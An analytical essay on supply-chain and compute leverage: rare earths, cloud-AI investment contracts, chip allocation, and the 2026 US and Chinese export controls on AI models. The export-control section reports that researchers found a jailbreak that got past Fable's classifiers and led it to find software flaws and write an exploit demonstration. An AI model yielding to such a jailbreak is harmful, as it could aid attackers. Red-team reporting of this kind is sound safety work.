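The main objection to China's strategy is that each use of the threat encourages other countries to build their own mines and refineries. After China held up rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japan invested in the Australian producer Lynas and cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. That helped, but Japan was still vulnerable because it bought most of its supply of a vital material from one country.

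A similar shift has begun elsewhere. Refining became slightly more concentrated in 2025 for most of the minerals the IEA tracks, with rare earths the main exception. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, adds that the new capacity outside China is still relatively small and that global investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent last year. In Shenzhen, Trump predicted that the United States would catch up with China in ten months. Dexter reports that the prediction met with scepticism, which is justified because the IEA expects the necessary investment to take a decade.

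The IEA thinks $60 billion is necessary. This is less than 1 percent of the output at risk, so governments and manufacturers could easily afford it together. Individual investors hesitate because China could let prices fall once a rival plant opens. China made new plants look less urgent when it suspended its October controls, but buyers who still need its licences know it can cut them off.

In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to remove this risk for MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine. It bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed a minimum price for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. But the mine's ore contains very little dysprosium or terbium, which China put under export licence in April.

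## Compute contracts between cloud companies and AI developers

In AI, suppliers more often buy shares in their customers than the reverse, unlike the Pentagon, which bought shares in MP Materials because it needed the company's metals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud computing businesses, have invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised to spend far more on renting computing power. The cloud companies decide who gets capacity and, like a state that controls a chokepoint, can demand as much as a customer would lose by switching to its next-best supplier.

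Developers reserve capacity a year or more in advance, and those that reserve too little have to buy more at short notice, which is usually expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, which it told investors cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

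A young AI developer cannot easily afford a multi-year contract, so cloud companies often combine the contract with an investment in the developer. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer agrees to spend the money on that company's cloud. The investor gets the money back as sales. If providing the computing power costs $600 million, the investor has in effect paid $600 million for $1 billion of shares. The deal is less attractive if other customers would have paid full price for the same capacity, because the investor gives up $1 billion of sales to get the shares.

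Developers often promise to spend much more with a cloud company than it invests in them. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even if Amazon invests the full amount, Anthropic will have to find at least three-quarters of the money elsewhere.

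### Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory. In return, Microsoft became the only company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft could have backed another laboratory, but few other companies could have built the computers OpenAI wanted. Microsoft later raised its commitment to $13 billion and received a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI kept one way out of the arrangement, since Microsoft's rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

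In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so it could have continued without OpenAI more easily than OpenAI could have without Microsoft.

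But after ChatGPT's success, other companies wanted to work with OpenAI, which soon needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data centres with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now seek capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft could choose to supply it instead. Such a right discourages other bidders, who may prepare an offer only to lose the business to Microsoft. The effect did not last long, because Microsoft did not want to build everything OpenAI asked for. By September OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle.

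Microsoft still had leverage as an investor. OpenAI needed its consent to become a more conventional company without a cap on investors' profits, and SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. That October, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would hold about 27 percent of the new company and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which left OpenAI free to choose its other suppliers. Within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

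Microsoft still had exclusive rights over much of the sale of OpenAI's models through the cloud when Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft feared that this would breach its contract with OpenAI, and the two companies changed the contract again in April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. The new agreement also drops the AGI clause, so OpenAI can no longer use it to end its payments to Microsoft.

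By then both companies had alternatives to each other. OpenAI could buy computing power from Amazon and Oracle, while Microsoft had invested in Anthropic and was building its own models, seven of which it released in June. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the new terms as freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI.

### Anthropic's suppliers

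Anthropic has never tied itself to one cloud company. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that the software that assigns work among them took years of significant investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That investment strengthens its bargaining position even if it never leaves a supplier, because each supplier knows that Anthropic could move some work elsewhere.

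Anthropic has much less freedom to reduce its total spending. By November 2026 it had promised to spend $900.9 billion, almost all on computing power and infrastructure, with some payments running until 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The table shows the largest contracts with named suppliers, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and, for Google, the higher amount that Rijo reports.

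| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? | Supplier's other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default | Provides finance |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | Until 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract | Investor, reseller, rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Rival, as owner of xAI |
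| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Until 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract | Investor, reseller, rival |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Until 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver | Investor, reseller, rival |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* explains that if Anthropic uses less computing power than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The SpaceX contract is the most flexible, but SpaceX can cancel it on the same terms. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore take back a large share of Anthropic's Nvidia chips in three months. The long contracts commit Anthropic to heavy spending, but they also protect it from such a loss.

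Anthropic is also leasing chips and data centres more directly, to rely less on cloud companies that compete with it. Other companies must then finance the equipment. Epoch AI explains that a long lease gives lenders a predictable income, but lenders have little evidence of how a young developer would cope with a downturn, so Broadcom and Google help to reassure them. In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom guaranteed part of the debt and could lose up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

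Anthropic can also pay some of its Broadcom rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which is when it is least able to find another lender, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes at 15 percent below the market price.

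### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships.

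The staff found that the investors had rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and that some could expect to be consulted on important decisions or to have exclusive rights over parts of the business. Developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, and they received discounted computing power. The partners also exchanged sensitive information, including details of models, chips and finances.

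The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and for the partners to change suppliers. They also thought cloud companies could learn things about AI development that their competitors could not. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later.

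According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic has since also warned investors in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Customers who bought Claude through the three companies' clouds provided 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. A cloud company that knows what these customers buy is well placed to offer them its own model.

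Competition authorities have mostly left the partnerships alone. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence but had not gained control. That month the US Justice Department, in its case over Google's search monopoly, dropped a proposal to make Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic had told the court that a forced sale would hurt it and reduce competition. In July the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden for any that might unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the partnerships it studied, although it has continued a wider investigation of Microsoft.

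Merger rules fit these deals badly because much of the influence comes from contracts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Google and Amazon can own large stakes without being able to elect a director, but they still supply the company with chips.

### How Nvidia chooses its customers

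Cloud companies also compete for scarce chips. When demand for Nvidia's processors far exceeded supply in 2023 and 2024, Nvidia decided how many each customer got. Jensen Huang said in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate them fairly and avoided sending chips to customers whose data centres were not ready. Jonathan Ross, who ran the competing chipmaker Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* that month that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their chips if they talked to rivals. Nvidia denied such practices. Fear of a delay could influence a buyer even if Nvidia never caused one, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that buyers chose freely. In December 2025 Nvidia hired Ross and licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion.

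Nvidia has a commercial reason to favour smaller cloud companies. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, so every customer that moves to a company without its own chips strengthens Nvidia's position. In 2023 Nvidia invested $100 million in one such company, CoreWeave, which became one of the first to offer the H100 on a large scale. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in an arrangement initially worth $6.3 billion. This reduces the risk for CoreWeave's lenders, much as Broadcom's guarantee does for Anthropic's lenders.

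Nvidia invests in AI developers as well. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's equipment. In February 2026 it agreed to a single investment of $30 billion instead. It has also offered Anthropic up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

AMD, which has a much smaller market share than Nvidia, gave OpenAI the right to buy about 10 percent of AMD's shares for a cent each, in stages, if OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose. Nvidia gets shares in its customers when it invests in them, but AMD had to give away its own shares to win a large order because OpenAI could easily buy from another supplier.

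### Windsurf and Claude

Anthropic also sells access to its models, and in 2025 it cut access for a customer that a competitor seemed about to buy. Windsurf made a popular coding tool that let users choose among AI models, including Claude. In the spring, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice.

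Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Both reasons are plausible, and they reinforce each other, since a company that has to turn customers away will naturally start with those that might help a competitor. Windsurf could offer Google's Gemini models instead, but many programmers preferred Claude.

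This was denial, like Anthropic's later ban on Chinese-owned customers, because Anthropic did not ask Windsurf for anything. The reason for it disappeared in July, when OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. The deal reportedly failed in part because Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI, which Windsurf had not signed, would have given Microsoft rights to Windsurf's technology. Google hired Mohan and licensed the technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic then restored access.

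Any developer that relies on a competitor's cloud has reason to fear the same treatment. CNA reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its computing power.

### Do the contracts keep competitors out?

The argument that these contracts entrench dominant companies is strongest for cloud computing and chips. A developer that must spend an investor's money on that investor's own products has less left for other suppliers, and it adapts its software to the investor's chips. Companies without such a partner find it hard to compete. Inflection, an AI developer that raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, lost most of its staff to Microsoft less than a year later. The main newcomer to succeed without relying on one of the big three clouds was xAI, which had Elon Musk's fortune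 behind it.

The opposite view is that these contracts finance competition. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17.0 billion, much of it from products that compete with those of its investors. Its sales alone could not have paid for enough computing power, and its investors accepted a competitor in return for shares and cloud revenue. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* notes that the end of exclusivity lets OpenAI seek computing power and customers from more companies. OpenAI's search for capacity has helped Oracle and CoreWeave compete with the largest cloud companies.

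The evidence favours the second view for AI models, although OpenAI and Anthropic are the successes, and nobody can count the companies that never found a backer. There is more reason to worry about cloud companies and chipmakers, because they earn money whichever developer wins. Exclusivity harmed competition more than the size of the contracts did. Competition between suppliers did more than any regulator to end OpenAI's exclusivity.

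### Suppliers that depend on their customers

Large commitments can also make the supplier dependent. The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales, disclosures show* reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year that ended in June 2026. Bloomberg estimates that OpenAI accounted for 70 percent of Microsoft's AI sales, but it provided less than 10 percent of total revenue, so Microsoft would survive losing it, with a much smaller AI business. OpenAI is more exposed, because about 81 percent of its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

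Google may be more dependent on Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic accounted for over 40 percent of Google's contracted future cloud revenue. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the $2 trillion of such contracts at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder.

How reliable these promises are depends on the developers' income. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), most of Anthropic's customers have promised much less, and many can cut their use or leave with little notice. If they do, Anthropic could cut back on training, which takes up much of its computing power, but it would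 still owe the money and might fall behind its rivals.

A cloud company owed this much has a reason to renegotiate before its customer fails, particularly if it also owns shares in that customer. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears share prices, debts and promised revenue could all suffer at once if AI earns less than expected.

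A supplier also depends less on a developer if others would rent its equipment. While computing power is scarce, Microsoft could quickly find new customers for Nvidia chips that OpenAI gave up, so it can be firm in negotiations. TPUs suit fewer customers, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease again. In a slump, even Nvidia chips would be hard to rent out, and a developer with a very large contract could probably demand better terms.

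## US and Chinese export controls on AI models in 2026

Anthropic's contracts give it some protection against suppliers that might want their computing power back, but no contract covered the US Commerce Department's order in June 2026 to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic's customers lost access as a result. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

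Until 2026, governments had controlled access to AI mainly by restricting chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it. In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on AI models.

### A letter to one company

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing software flaws.

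Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. BIS normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

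Lutnick's letter was much broader. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In American export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered users abroad, temporary visa holders in the United States and some of Anthropic's researchers. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

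AI companies usually block a country by checking where a customer's internet connection or payment comes from, but neither reveals citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality, which could let it obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners, or only citizens of certain countries. A cut-off like that would harm the United States less, so a threat to impose one would be easier to believe.

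### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier and rival. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

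The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had produced only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

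If those tests are right, foreign spies could get everything the order withheld from other sources. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, and that a testing centre within the Commerce Department was responsible for such evaluations (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre agreed that even Fable's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

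The best argument for the order is that an attacker might do serious damage within days, so officials could not wait for a full analysis. This would justify a short pause, but it does not explain why officials singled out one company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the order, so many people suspected a political motive. But the government lifted the order within three weeks, once the company had changed its safeguards.

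### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Fable remained restricted. Mythos came back first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because officials could vet its small number of users. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

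On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

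The order was meant to keep the models from foreigners, but Anthropic, an American company, made the concessions. Its position was much like that of the universities that the Pentagon audited, since it could not easily move to another country and was losing sales of its best product every day. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and described this as voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. In late June OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first.

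Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. The letters also avoid some internal checks, because BIS can send them without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Anthropic had called for a legal process to block unsafe releases, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order did not meet that standard. Kessler expects more rules on releasing such models, but told the committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

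### Is using a model an export?

Export law clearly covers a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. But Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, and lawyers disagree about whether providing them counts as an export.

The strongest argument against the government comes from its own earlier interpretations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The deemed-export rule also applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. People who chat with Fable do not see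 its weights or its design.

The government could reply that distillation lets customers extract some of a model's ability from its answers, as Anthropic has often warned. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the finished product, which the deemed-export rule still does not cover. The comparison is reasonable, though distilling a model on a large scale may be easier than reconstructing a complicated program.

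Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore count as technology. But this argument would justify controls only on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreigner's use of Fable, even for harmless tasks such as translation.

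Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is a weak basis for restricting Canadians and Germans.

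The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but the second letter exempted all the company's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. The restriction on customers' remote use affected the most people and had the most doubtful legal basis. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the question, so the government can try the same method again.

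### How allies reacted

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had already built Fable into their work. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider for critical systems.

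The European Commission accepted that powerful AI might need controls but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," said its spokesman Thomas Regnier (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). In practice Americans had lost access too. The clearest discrimination came on 26 June, when American organisations received the exemptions for Mythos.

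G7 leaders met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI and discussed giving allies access through approved partners (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

The order won no concessions from these governments because Washington made no demands of them, but it did make them doubt American promises. In 2025 the administration had planned for allies to build on American AI, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order risked encouraging them to do the opposite.

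### China's draft of 16 October

China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 it and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require licences, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The proposed bans cover large models trained on China's core data, the most sensitive class under its data law. They also cover powerful AI agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, and AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking such systems. The licence requirements extend to chip design, computing clusters and tools for finding software flaws, as well as to the core technology of large models. That includes a model's weights, source code, design and training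 methods. A model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation

The first test reuses a threshold from the Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing power (ChinaTalk (2026)). The size test matters more for now, because Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small share of their weights for each word. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A developer could stay just below the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. The ranking test would be harder to avoid, because rankings can cover safety, efficiency or usage as well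 as performance.

A separate entry would require licences for models of any size trained on "important data", the class below core data, even if the data never left China. A model would be exempt if the important data were legally public, or if they made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer met several conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. If regulators measured the share in tokens, a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek's V3 could use up to 14.8 billion tokens of important data under this second exemption.

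The way a company takes a model abroad matters as much as the model itself. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that needs a licence.

| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No licence |
| The developer publishes its weights | Automatic licence, and no control once the weights are public |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
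| The developer sells or licenses the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

Washington's June order restricted the use of hosted models, but Beijing's draft would not. The difference suits each country's industry. The leading American developers keep their best weights secret, so controlling use is the only way to deny foreigners access to those models. Chinese developers release many of their weights publicly, so Beijing can influence only what they have not yet released.

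Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals, so the bans and licences are not yet in force. But since 16 October companies have had to register with the ministry before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or transfer control of them to a foreign owner, even if the deal was already under way.

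ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included interim registration, and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. Registration of foreign takeovers also recalls Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese regulators forced the companies to reverse the deal. Under the final rules a sale like this could need an export licence, so a company could not escape Chinese control just by moving abroad. It is less clear whether developers must register before they publish weights. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which might include open releases, and Akin says the scope of registration is unsettled.

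*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the state-affiliated Global Times, calls the revision routine, says most AI technology will remain free to export, and argues that the uncontrolled spread of tools such as malicious-code generators is dangerous. Beijing published its thresholds and asked for comments, which Washington did not do before its June order. But Chinese ministries would have wide discretion over the top-ten test and what counts as important data.

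### Why Chinese companies give models away

Publishing a model's weights costs a developer revenue, because customers can run the model without paying. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies have gained trust, worldwide use and name recognition in return. A German manufacturer unwilling to send its designs to a server in Hangzhou can run Qwen on its own computers. The developer needs no chips of its own to serve that customer, which helps when chips are scarce. Outside programmers also improve the model at no cost to the developer. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the best outside adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the developers' own releases, especially among small models.

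The Chinese government has promoted openness too. Jin and colleagues identify three aims in its policy documents: to attract more developers, influence technical standards and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Chinese-made open models also weaken American leverage by giving other countries an alternative to Claude.

American controls may have strengthened China's strategy of open development. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects on GitHub in order to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans, with the largest difference around the chip controls. However, the Chinese increase was only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and Chinese developers may have been responding to new models released at about the same time. China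 was also encouraging open development before the main chip controls, so the controls probably reinforced an existing policy.

Open weights bring China influence but little leverage, since it cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. Under the draft, Beijing would gain some leverage over future models, because it could stop granting automatic licences and withhold the next version. In the short run, the draft may encourage more openness. ChinaTalk expects developers to rush to release large models before the rules become final, and publishing the weights would remain simpler than selling them to one foreign customer. Stricter rules could push developers towards online services, which they can cut off at any time, but serving the world online would take far more chips than China has.

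### Will allies build their own?

Cutting off allies is usually said to risk driving them to build substitutes, and the standard example is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, even though they were allies and GPS was free. Galileo began service in 2016, and China completed its worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020. The possibility of a cut-off was enough to persuade governments to spend a combined tens of billions of dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, on these systems and Russia's revived GLONASS.

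A leading AI model is out of date within a year or so, whereas a navigation system keeps working for decades if its satellites are replaced. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that spent $300 million to match the leaders this year would have to spend about $1 billion next year and $3.7 billion the year after. Even at 2.4 times a year, the average since 2016, the third year's run would cost $1.7 billion. Matching the leaders would also take much more electricity. A single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

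Countries can also use open models as a substitute, whereas Europe had none when it built Galileo. These models score close to the best closed ones on general tests but are weaker in some areas that matter for security. In July, British and American government testers had the open model Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. If a country lost access to American models, open models would therefore be adequate for most office work but weaker for testing its own defences.

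European spending plans are so far weak evidence of the June order's effect. Britain launched its £500 million sovereign AI fund in April, and the European Commission was already promoting European AI before Anthropic shut off its models. Macron promised more money afterwards, but partly to press Trump to restore access. Europeans lost access for less than three weeks, so their governments may invest less than they would after a long cut-off.

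Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that cannot afford to train leading models to use at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to keep the weights of an open model on domestic computers. They also recommend negotiating guarantees from Washington, such as published criteria for restrictions and advance consultation. In July, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, had analysed the same episode from the point of view of American interests in *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*. Both think unexplained orders push users towards rivals, but the institute is mainly concerned with who gains those users, while Woodward and Rogoyski focus on how the users can protect themselves.

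The two analyses also agree that Chinese models are an imperfect fallback. The institute warned that Beijing might stop sharing them, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Three months later, China's draft provided a legal way to stop. China would make the gain the institute feared only if Beijing kept granting the automatic licences.

Washington could also restrict the use of Chinese models. In July, after reports that officials were considering this, an association representing 179 founders and companies asked the government to keep open models available to American developers. Because of the risk of restrictions, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a website or cloud company. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then cut off access to the model, though the stored copy would fall further behind with each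 new release. Running it would still take a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.
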